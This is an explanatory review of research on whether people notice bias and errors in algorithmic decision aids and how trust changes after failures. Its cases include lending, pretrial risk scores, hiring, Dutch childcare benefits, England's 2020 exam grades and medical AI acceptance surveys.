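People have to compare a model's errors between groups to notice bias. That is harder than noticing whether the model is often wrong, which many people already cannot do. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and another 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. Each participant assessed 40 real cases and earned more for better predictions. The model that scored defendants had an AUC of 0.66, similar to that of COMPAS.

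Green and Chen presented the scores in five ways for each of two subjects. For example, some participants saw only the number, some also saw an explanation, and some learned the true outcome after each case. People who had seen the score perform better did not rate it as more accurate in any of the ten combinations, and in three they rated it as less accurate. People relied more on better predictions in only one combination, and relied less on them in three.

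Everyone assessing defendants used the same score, so its performance varied from person to person only because they saw different cases. That variation may have been too small to notice. Still, learning every outcome did not help people judge the score, and in real courts and banks the outcomes take months or years to become known.

The participants also used the court score differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the score's influence in nearly the same way as weight of advice, but for most participants the starting point was the average prediction of other people who had assessed the same defendant without the score, rather than the participant's own first estimate. In the version that showed only the number, a score higher than this average had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. For example, if people without the score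 put a defendant's risk at 30% on average and the score was 50%, participants who saw the score would put the risk at 40% for a Black defendant but only about 32% for a white one.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, they tended to lower their estimates more for white defendants, but this difference was smaller and mostly not significant. Only 4.4% of participants said they had considered race. An audit of the score alone would miss this bias, because it arises from how people use the score.

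People's predictions departed from the score by different amounts for Black and white defendants. Asking people to make their own prediction before seeing the score reduced that difference from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. But the participants were members of the public working online, and judges might use a score differently.

### Direct and hidden bias in a lending model

A model's bias is easier to see if the model uses sex than if it uses something associated with sex. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases in an experiment with 350 people. Participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women.

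The researchers started with real loan records and assigned each applicant a gender, so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. In the direct version, they gave the model and the participants each applicant's gender. In the hidden version, they replaced gender with the applicant's university, and the model had learned to rate people from women's colleges lower. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction.

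Everyone first assessed ten applicants, five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. The researchers then disclosed that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% that US guidelines use as a test for discrimination. In the hidden version, some participants also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then assessed ten more applicants.

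The table shows how each change affected participants' ratings of the model's fairness, the ratio of women's to men's approval rates in their own decisions, and their accuracy. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| What changed | Perceived fairness | Ratio of women's to men's approvals | Accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct bias** | | | |
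| Explanations added | −0.89* | −0.13* | +4* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −1 |
| **Hidden bias** | | | |
| Explanations added | +0.11 | −0.10* | +2* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanations | −0.42* | +0.06 | −2* |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.43* | +0.10* | −2* |
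| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* | −2* |

As in Kaufman and colleagues' loan study, explanations could make people see a model as less fair. But they did so only when the chart listed gender, and even then people's decisions became more biased. Participants who saw explanations of the direct bias approved women at a rate 13 percentage points lower than those who saw none, but approved men at nearly the same rate.

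Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions, and some participants' comments support this. People who saw that the model had marked an applicant down for attending a women's college sometimes wrote that the college was not a good one, even though the women's colleges had similar national rankings to the others.

When the bias was hidden, disclosure worked best with explanations. Participants who saw explanations approved 10 percentage points more women after learning about both the bias and the colleges. Without explanations, the same disclosure made participants think the model was less fair but did not significantly change the ratio of approvals. They may have known that the model was biased without being able to tell which predictions to overrule. One participant suspected that an applicant's college was for women but did not know how to find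 discrimination in the charts.

The improvement looks smaller when the comparison is with participants who received neither explanations nor disclosure. Participants who received explanations and full disclosure rated the model's fairness 1.01 points lower than that group for direct bias and 0.46 points lower for hidden bias. But their approval ratios were only 0.01 and 0.03 higher, differences that could easily be due to chance. Disclosure had mostly undone the harm from the explanations, without clearly making decisions fairer than they were with no extra information.

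The accuracy figures partly reflect how the researchers built the data. They made women less likely to repay and used the same assumption to estimate whether each decision was correct, so a participant who ignored gender would lose some accuracy. A lender whose male and female customers repaid equally often might lose no accuracy by correcting the bias.

The effects of disclosure are also less certain than those of explanations, because every participant received some form of disclosure before the second round. Some of the change between rounds may have come from practice, or from the fairness questions that participants answered after the first round.

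### Undetected and disclosed bias

Goyal and colleagues also measured trust in the model, which was biased throughout. When the bias was hidden, explanations alone did not lower trust, and they made the model seem more predictable. After the researchers added full disclosure, participants had less confidence in the model, felt less safe relying on it and were more wary of it.

This suggests that distrust depends more on whether people discover the bias than on the bias itself. Doctors at a hospital could trust a seriously biased model for years, then stop trusting it within days of an audit, even though the model had not become worse. Their earlier trust would therefore not be evidence that the model was good.

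But people can discover bias without being told about it. Participants who saw gender in the explanations judged the model unfair before any disclosure, and disclosure then barely changed their opinion. People can also lose trust over a bias that does not exist. In the investment game, a false warning turned people away from the fair model.

The evidence that undetected bias leaves trust intact is weaker than the evidence that disclosing bias lowers it. Jabbour and colleagues' main result concerned diagnostic accuracy, which does not show how much clinicians trusted the model, since they can follow a model they do not much trust. Goyal and colleagues did measure trust, but did not compare the biased model with a fair one. While the bias was hidden, participants rated the model's performance about 0.3 points below that of AI in general on a five-point scale. They may have noticed that the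 model was often wrong, since it was only about 65% accurate. An undetected bias could also lower trust through the mistakes it causes, without anyone realising that these mistakes fall mainly on one group.

Trust can also affect whether people discover a bias. Participants who trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to recognise the hidden bias, and tended to make less fair decisions before the researchers disclosed it. Some still trusted the AI after the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

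People who lose trust in a model may not make better decisions. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which people who thought a model less fair overruled it more often, including when this made the outcome less fair. Relying less on a biased model helps the disadvantaged group only if people overrule the predictions that treat that group unfairly.

### Following a model after noticing its mistakes

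A model's bias can influence people even when it is large enough to see. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from simulated language models. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

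Participants followed a moderate bias in either direction. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that with a severely biased AI, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. Wilson said in the university's press release, quoted by HR Dive, that people were willing to accept the AI's bias unless it was obvious. But the 90% figure suggests that most people either did not notice even a severe bias or did not object to it. It also casts doubt on human review as a safeguard. In a survey cited by HRD, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said that they never reject applicants without human review.

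Medicine needs a similar test of language models. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 US doctors assess a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, then reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4. This design can show whether advice changes how doctors treat the two patients, but not whether doctors would notice and reject biased advice, because the researchers did not vary the model's bias.

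In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants directly whether they had noticed any mistakes. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging which of two colours of cell was more common. The AI was right about every kind of image except one, which it always got wrong. The bias was therefore a consistent error, not a difference between groups of people.

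In the third experiment, 80.7% of the 197 participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice. Yet while the AI was on, participants misclassified 37% of the images on which it was wrong, compared with 7% for people who had not yet used it. Those who noticed nothing cannot account for all these errors. Even if they had followed the AI every time, the others must have misclassified at least 22% of these images:

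(37% − 19.3%) / 80.7% = 22%

People who notice a mistake may still rely on the AI, because they can treat the mistake as an isolated lapse without working out when the next one will occur. Some participants may also have noticed only late in the task. Those who first did the task without the AI made as many of these errors once they had it as those who used it from the start.

Warnings help somewhat. In their later work, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the images on which the AI was wrong, although only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the task. The students given no figure estimated on average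 that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but still followed it more than the other groups did.

In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced these errors, from about 30% to 17%. Neither kind of warning made people noticeably worse at classifying the images the AI got right, so people had not simply rejected all its advice. But in a third experiment, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

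### Bias that remains after the model is gone

Vicente and Matute also tested what happened after they switched the AI off. In the second of their 2023 experiments, people who had used the AI misclassified 18% of the images on which the AI had been wrong, compared with 5% of people who had never used it. In the third, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was switched off. People who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistake to new images in which the two colours were equally common.

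Participants may have learned the wrong rule from the AI, or needed time to start examining the images carefully again. The warnings in the later work reduced the errors people still made after the AI was turned off, but had no detectable effect on how they classified the ambiguous images.

These participants continued the task immediately, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts. They were also students and online volunteers learning an invented diagnosis, so they lacked the knowledge that a doctor could use to reject a bad habit. But experience may not protect doctors completely. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. If staff can learn a biased model's mistakes this way, a hospital that withdraws the model will also need to check the decisions staff make without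 it.

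## Trust after failures of systems in use

Unlike the advice in these experiments, failures of systems in use harm real people, such as patients, borrowers and job applicants, and news of them can reach a whole country. But researchers cannot assign such failures at random, so they can only compare trust before and after a failure or ask people whether it affected them.

### Self-driving cars

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the driver of a Tesla Model X died in a crash in California. After these crashes, the share of US drivers who told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose by 10 percentage points, Insurance Journal reported. The table shows this rise beside AAA's other results.

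| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | about 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the two deaths | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars did not reach a new high after the deaths. *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2017) reported that three quarters of drivers were afraid a year earlier. Fear fell by about 12 percentage points within the year, and *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that millennials were leading the change. After the crashes, fear rose more among millennials than in any other generation, from 49% to 64%. So the crashes may have undone a recent gain in confidence, mostly among millennials. But the late 2017 figure could also have been a temporary low, in which case fear would have risen again without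 any crash.

The rise in 2023 was larger and is harder to connect to a particular event. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* gives a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the 13-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said AAA had not expected such a decline in trust and pointed to widely reported crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars.

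Those crashes involved driver assistance, which a person must supervise, while AAA asked about cars that drive themselves. If Brannon is right, people generalised from one technology to the other. Many may not have known the difference, since 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision.

Fewer drivers feared self-driving cars in 2025 than in early 2017, but fewer trusted them too. The share who would trust one fell from 19% to 13%, while the share who were unsure rose from 4% to 26%. Interest has also weakened. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of drivers who consider the development of self-driving cars a priority fell from 18% in 2022 to 13% in 2025.

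The evidence since then is mixed. The AAA Foundation recorded declining comfort with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, but Broderick reported in October 2026 that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars (*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*). In a June 2026 poll, Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

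The effect of the crashes and recalls of 2025 and 2026 on trust is hard to determine from such polls because robotaxi services were expanding at the same time. A safe ride might reassure people while news of a crash alarms them, and a national average combines the two effects. To separate them, pollsters would need to survey the same people before and after a recall, or compare cities that gained a robotaxi service with similar cities that did not.

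### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that one indicator was Dutch citizenship, and that applicants without it received higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them.

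The bias stayed hidden for years. Officials handling the cases saw a score but not the information behind it, and the tax authority refused to tell parents what they had supposedly done wrong. The wider scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, became public in 2018. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had discriminated unlawfully. The regulator's chairman said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", the Associated Press (2020) reported.

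Accounts differ on whether the problem involved foreign nationality or dual nationality. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that a self-learning algorithm treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the tax authority separately kept illegal records of whether Dutch citizens had a second nationality.

The government resigned in January 2021 and announced a fixed sum of compensation for victims. That November, the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). This kind of profiling continued after the scandal, and in May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to look for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

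For *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, Kanne and Driessen (2021) surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults on 1 and 2 March 2021, less than two months after the government resigned. Almost everyone (97%) had heard of the affair, and 71% said it had reduced their trust in the government. Yet the share who trusted members of parliament had risen from 43% in February 2018 to 49%, and the share who trusted ministers had risen from 45% to 49%.

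Both results can be accurate. Someone who already distrusted the government can say the affair made things worse without giving a lower answer on the trust question. Supporters of several of the parties with the least trusting voters were among the most likely to report damage, although supporters of some parties with above-average trust often reported it too. Other events may also have raised trust by more than the affair lowered it. The pandemic is one possibility, although more respondents said the government's handling of it had lowered their trust (36%) than raised it (17%).

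The tax authority's own annual survey comes closer to the institution that failed. These are the average grades from 1 to 10 in Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025):

| Who graded the tax authority | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private taxpayers | 6.60 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.44 |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 6.77 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 6.70 |
| Tax advisers | 6.51 | 6.62 | 6.43 | 6.87 |

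Private taxpayers' grades rose from 6.38 to 6.60 in the year after the scandal became public. They began to fall in 2020 and were lowest in 2023. The steepest drop, from 6.45 to 6.08, came between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, around the time of the official findings and the government's resignation. This timing suggests that the findings, or the much greater publicity they brought, did more damage than the first reports.

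By 2025 the grade had mostly recovered, but trust had not. The survey also measures trust on a scale from 1 to 5, using statements such as that the authority keeps its promises and treats people in the same situation equally. Among private taxpayers, this score was 3.2 in 2021 and 3.0 in 2025. The authority changed some of the statements in 2025, but says this does not fully explain the drop from the year before.

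Less information is available about the people who claim benefits. Motivaction's *Toeslagenmonitor*, the first in a series of surveys of claimants, appeared in December 2020, so the series has no figures from before the scandal.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, schools estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved. An algorithm then adjusted these estimates to keep standards in line with earlier years. It was a statistical formula and not strictly a machine-learning model, but it raised the same question of fairness. Because the algorithm used each school's past results, critics argued that it held back able pupils at schools that had previously done badly.

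The problem emerged much faster than in the Netherlands, because schools could compare the results for A-levels (the exams pupils take at about 18) with the estimates they had submitted. Within days the government changed course and gave each pupil the higher of their school's estimate and the adjusted grade.

YouGov ran a survey that November and December, commissioned by Ofqual, the exams regulator responsible for the algorithm. Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) compares answers about qualifications in general with answers about those awarded in 2020. GCSEs are the exams pupils take at about 16.

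| Share who agreed | In general | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A levels are trusted | 82% | 29% |
| GCSEs are trusted | 75% | 27% |
| A-level standards are maintained | 50% | 20% |
| The appeals process for A levels is fair | 47% | 30% |

These are some of the largest differences in trust recorded around a failed algorithm, but the algorithm was only one possible cause. The questionnaire described the grades pupils finally received, which were never lower than their school's estimate. Some respondents may have distrusted these grades because they seemed too generous, or because nobody had sat an exam. Pupils received their GCSE results after the government had abandoned the downgrades, yet people trusted the 2020 GCSEs no more than the A levels. Doubts also extended to schools. Among teachers and heads, 41% were confident that malpractice in 2020 had been fairly investigated, compared with 71%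 in general.

The loss of trust seems to have been limited to that year's grades. Education Business' *Ofqual releases latest perceptions of qualifications* (2020) gives results published in July 2020, before the failure, when 82% trusted A levels and 74% trusted GCSEs. A few months after the failure, the figures for the exams in general were almost identical, and more people than before thought both were marked accurately. Respondents may have found it easy to separate 2020 from other years because the questionnaire asked about it separately and reminded them how unusual it had been. But among young people, who had the most at stake, trust in A levels in general fell from 86% to 80%.

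An earlier dispute shows that people can lose confidence in grading even when no such algorithm is used. Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and Other Qualifications* (2013) found that 81% of headteachers and 64% of teachers said the 2012 controversy over GCSE English grades had affected their confidence in GCSEs "a lot" or "a fair amount". Among English teachers the figure was 94%. People in 2020 may therefore have been reacting mainly to grades they thought unjust, and might have reacted much the same way if a committee had set them.

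### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show what staff did when a model gave them wrong information, whereas the surveys above measure what people say. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 while deciding whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. If the model estimates a very high risk that a child will have to be removed from home, an investigation is "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

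After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed the model some incorrect information. For example, database queries sometimes returned zeros for events that had happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out cases where the law required an investigation.

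| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Those the correct score would flag as mandatory, before the launch | 58% |
| Those the correct score would flag as mandatory, after the launch | 71% |
| Those that workers saw flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Those that workers saw wrongly flagged as mandatory | 57% |

The workers used the model, since they began investigating more of the cases it rated as dangerous. But they were less likely to investigate a flagged case when the flag was wrong, even though ignoring a flag took extra effort. They still had more than half of the wrongly flagged cases investigated.

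The hotline workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were usually right to investigate the families whose scores were too low. Social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of these families, but for only 15% of the others.

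The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did much worse with a biased diagnostic model. One likely reason for the difference is that the Allegheny workers could check the score against the phone call and the county's own records, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have always had one, might be less able to correct it.

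The fault was a failure of accuracy, not worse treatment of one group. The researchers did look for racial differences in how staff used the model. After the launch, the share of reports investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. They found no sign that staff, unlike the online participants who judged defendants with a risk score, followed the model's recommendations more readily for Black families.

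None of this measures trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that a worker may trust the score as an estimate of long-term risk and still set it aside because of something the caller said. They also cite interviews and workshops on how affected communities feel about such tools in child welfare. People's general distrust of the child-welfare system and the way agencies communicate risk information to staff and families both influenced whether people thought the process was fair. A more accurate or less biased score would address only part of that distrust.

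### Limits of before-and-after evidence

To know how much trust a failure cost, one has to know what would have happened without it:

effect of the failure = observed change − change that would have happened anyway

AAA recorded a 10-point rise in fear after the deaths in 2018. If fear would otherwise have fallen by another 5 points, the deaths raised it by 15. If it would have returned to its early 2017 level anyway, they had no effect. There is no way to tell from the survey which is right, because it covered the whole country and news of the deaths was national, so there was no similar group of drivers who had not been exposed to the news.

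A comparison group can help estimate a scandal's effect, but the estimate depends on the group chosen. Between 2019 and 2021, the grade that Dutch private taxpayers gave the tax authority fell by 0.52. Tax advisers' grade rose by 0.11, and small businesses' grade fell by 0.27. The estimated effect of the scandal on private taxpayers' grade is therefore −0.63 with advisers as the comparison group and −0.25 with small businesses. Neither group is a good comparison, because both heard about the scandal. Advisers also know the authority from daily work, which may have made them less sensitive to the news.

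Several possible causes of distrust also occurred together. Amnesty International lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, unjustified accusations, poor information and obstruction of legal procedures alongside discrimination. The authority could accuse parents of fraud because of a missing signature or a late payment. Pressure to recover the cost of the investigations gave officials a reason to pursue people whether or not the accusations were correct. A fair model would have spread the accusations more evenly, but many families would still have lost their money.

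People may also blame the institution rather than its model. When Kanne and Driessen asked what further consequences the affair should have, the options included a more humane government, better laws and an end to checks based on people's origin, but none mentioned algorithms. Of those who wanted more consequences, 59% chose a more humane government and about half chose an end to origin-based checks. Respondents could choose both without knowing that a model had been involved.

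National surveys also include too few of the people harmed to show much about their trust. If the tax authority had wronged 30,000 of the roughly 14 million adults in the Netherlands, a random sample of 914 taxpayers would include about two of them. The decline in the authority's grade therefore reflects how people responded to news about others. The victims may have lost far more trust, and much of that loss may have been warranted.

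### Failures of accuracy and failures of fairness

A fatal crash is a failure of accuracy or safety, and its victim could be anyone. There is better evidence that such failures reduce trust than that bias does. AAA asked people about their fear a few months before the deaths in 2018 and again soon afterwards, and the change was too large to dismiss as chance. The Allegheny records add evidence about reliance. They show that staff gave less weight to a score when it was wrong, although staff may not have known that the model was faulty.

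In the Dutch and English cases, error and unfairness occurred together. A parent whom the authority wrongly accused of fraud also suffered discrimination if a foreign passport had raised the parent's score. A pupil whose grade was too low because of the school's past results was graded both inaccurately and unfairly. The surveys recorded how people felt about the whole affair, so they cannot show how much trust either system would have lost if its mistakes had been equally likely for everyone.

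Some evidence suggests that the discrimination mattered in its own right. When Kanne and Driessen invited people to explain their views, many were angry that the government systematically distrusted its citizens, assumed the worst of them and also discriminated. But we cannot tell from these comments how much each grievance mattered, and they concern trust in the government rather than in a model.

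There is better evidence for how fatal crashes affected trust than for how the Dutch model did, but this does not mean that the crashes had a larger effect. A fatal crash is public within hours, and AAA already had a regular survey that could measure the response. Dutch parents did not know that a model was scoring them, and nobody asked them how much they trusted it while it was in use.

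## Experiments on what makes people accept a high-stakes model

When a deployed system fails, several things usually go wrong at once, so it is hard to tell which safeguard would have preserved people's trust. Conjoint experiments can estimate the effect of each safeguard separately, because participants choose between options whose features vary at random.

### A rash diagnosed by AI

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a clinic, a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. All the visits used AI and cost the same. One pair looked like this:

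| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information |
| AI's performance | Better than a specialist | About the same as a general practitioner |
| Clinician present | Yes | No |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No | Yes |
| Certified by the local hospital | Yes | No |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US medical centre | No | No |

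Someone who chooses the first visit gets a more accurate AI and a clinician, but gives up federal approval and accepts an AI that learned mostly from one kind of patient. A single choice like this cannot reveal which feature decided it. But because the researchers varied every feature at random, visits with a clinician were on average the same in all other respects as visits without one. The effect of a feature is therefore a simple difference:

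effect = share of visits with the feature that people chose − share of visits without it that people chose

A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. People had to choose one visit from every pair, so they must have chosen about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In about half of the pairs, both visits or neither had a clinician, which makes this difference smaller. When only one visit had a clinician, people chose it about 68% of the time.

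### Accuracy, clinicians and certificates

The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 (31.0 to 33.9) |
| AI equal to a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 (23.4 to 26.2) |
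| AI equal to a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 (17.7 to 20.5) |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 (17.3 to 19.5) |
| Representative training data | No information | 11.9 (10.6 to 13.1) |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 (6.8 to 8.8) |
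| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information | No significant difference |

The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most, but it ranks first only because the comparison includes an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. More than half of the 32.5 points comes from not being that AI. Among AIs at least as good as a general practitioner, being better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, which is less than having a clinician present adds. If a hospital would never knowingly install an AI worse than its own doctors, keeping a clinician in the room may persuade more patients than making the AI more accurate.

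### Biased data and missing information

Telling people that the training data was disproportionately white, male and wealthy did not put them off the model any more than telling them nothing about the data. The researchers used a very strict test, so a penalty of about two points might not have reached significance, but even that would be small compared with the other effects.

People may still have cared about the data. If skewed data did no worse than no information, representative data must also have beaten skewed data by about 12 points, slightly more than the effect of FDA approval.

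People who are told nothing about a model's data may assume the data is biased, so an admission of bias only confirms what they expected. This would support the argument that bias causes distrust, because suspicion of bias would then reduce trust in every model whose makers say nothing about its data. It would also fit Utz's finding that women suspected even an unbiased lending algorithm of discrimination.

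Alternatively, people may have given the warning little weight. They were told who was in the dataset but not that the AI would misread anyone's rash, and participants who had just read that the AI was better than a specialist may have considered the matter settled. If so, representative data might have helped because it sounded like a sign of general quality. In the experiments with photographs of faces, most people similarly failed to notice skewed training data and reacted only to the biased results.

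In a small study of insurance premiums by Angerschmid and colleagues, students trusted a system less after reading that it was unfair, which gives some reason to doubt that people always assume bias. But those students learned that men paid more, a clearer sign of unfairness than the make-up of a dataset. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask people who are told nothing about the data what they think is in it. They could also state the AI's error rate for each group, so that nobody had to work out how skewed data might affect it.

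Bracic and colleagues found that men and women did not differ significantly in how they responded to the data, so opposite reactions by sex do not explain the result. But 62% of the sample was white, so the average could partly hide a stronger reaction among other groups.

A breast-screening experiment found that people do respond when the description states how many patients like them the data represent. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, had 802 Australians aged 40 to 74, all but one of them women, choose between screening programmes that used AI. Waiting time for results was one of the features, so dividing the weight of any other feature by the weight of one day's wait converts it into days:

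days = weight of the feature / weight of one day's wait

An AI that represented only half of women had a weight of −0.231 in participants' choices compared with one that represented all women, and each day's wait had a weight of −0.030. Participants would therefore have waited about eight extra days for the more representative AI.

| Feature | Compared with | Days people would wait to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
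| AI represents 75% of women | All women | 3 |
| AI represents half of women | All women | 8 |
| One specialist and one AI read the scan | Two specialists who can see the AI's results | 10 |
| Specialists see only the scans that the AI does not consider very low-risk | Two specialists who can see the AI's results | 21 |
| A foreign company owns the AI for profit | The health department owns it | 28 |
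| AI alone reads the scan | Two specialists who can see the AI's results | 38 |

Participants cared about representation, but much less than about who owned the AI and whether specialists still read the scans. Faster service could not overcome some of these objections, because Australian women currently wait about two weeks for results and no programme could deliver them 21 days sooner.

The averages also conceal a division. For 40% of participants accuracy mattered most, 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% had concerns about it.

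### Testing for discrimination

Two similar surveys asked more directly about testing for bias. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, and *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore. Participants chose between AI systems that a hospital might use for their diagnosis or treatment. For each feature of these systems, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least attractive versions, then divided it by the sum of the gaps for all features.

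| Feature | Denmark | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well anyone can explain the decision | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether someone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% | about 9% |

In both countries, a test for discrimination mattered more than performance, which seems to contradict the American result. The results probably differ mostly because every system in these two surveys performed at least as well as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues write that including a worse one would probably have made performance matter more.

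The two surveys are among the better evidence that concern about bias affects which medical AI people accept. But participants learned only whether the system had been tested, not whether it had passed. The Danish survey's introduction also mentioned that AI systems sometimes treat patients unjustly, which may have alerted some participants to a problem they would not have thought of.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used such choices to measure preferences for health AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that the studies covered. Only seven studies included a feature about fairness, and it never ranked first. In one experiment, response times ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes while accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, which could by itself make speed look unimportant. Fairness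 could also look unimportant if a study presents it as a test for discrimination, which is a milder feature than a model that misses twice as many cancers in one group.

### An AI clinic or a specialist

In all these experiments, people mostly chose between different uses of AI. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, let people avoid AI altogether. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 US adults to choose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where a nurse would take samples and an AI would do the analysis. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the doctor and 47.1% the AI clinic.

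The researchers varied eight parts of the story at random. The table shows how each one affected the odds of choosing the AI clinic. The intervals in the last five rows are approximate.

| What the story included | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Studies have proved the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | 1.24 to 1.77 |
| A counsellor at the AI clinic listens to the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 | 1.07 to 1.52 |
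| The family doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| The AI tailors its advice using 36 measurements | 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.32 |
| Designers have tested the AI to prevent racial bias | 1.10 | 0.92 to 1.31 |
| Designers have tested the AI to prevent financial bias | 1.10 | 0.92 to 1.31 |
| Severity of the illness (leukaemia or sleep apnoea) | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 |
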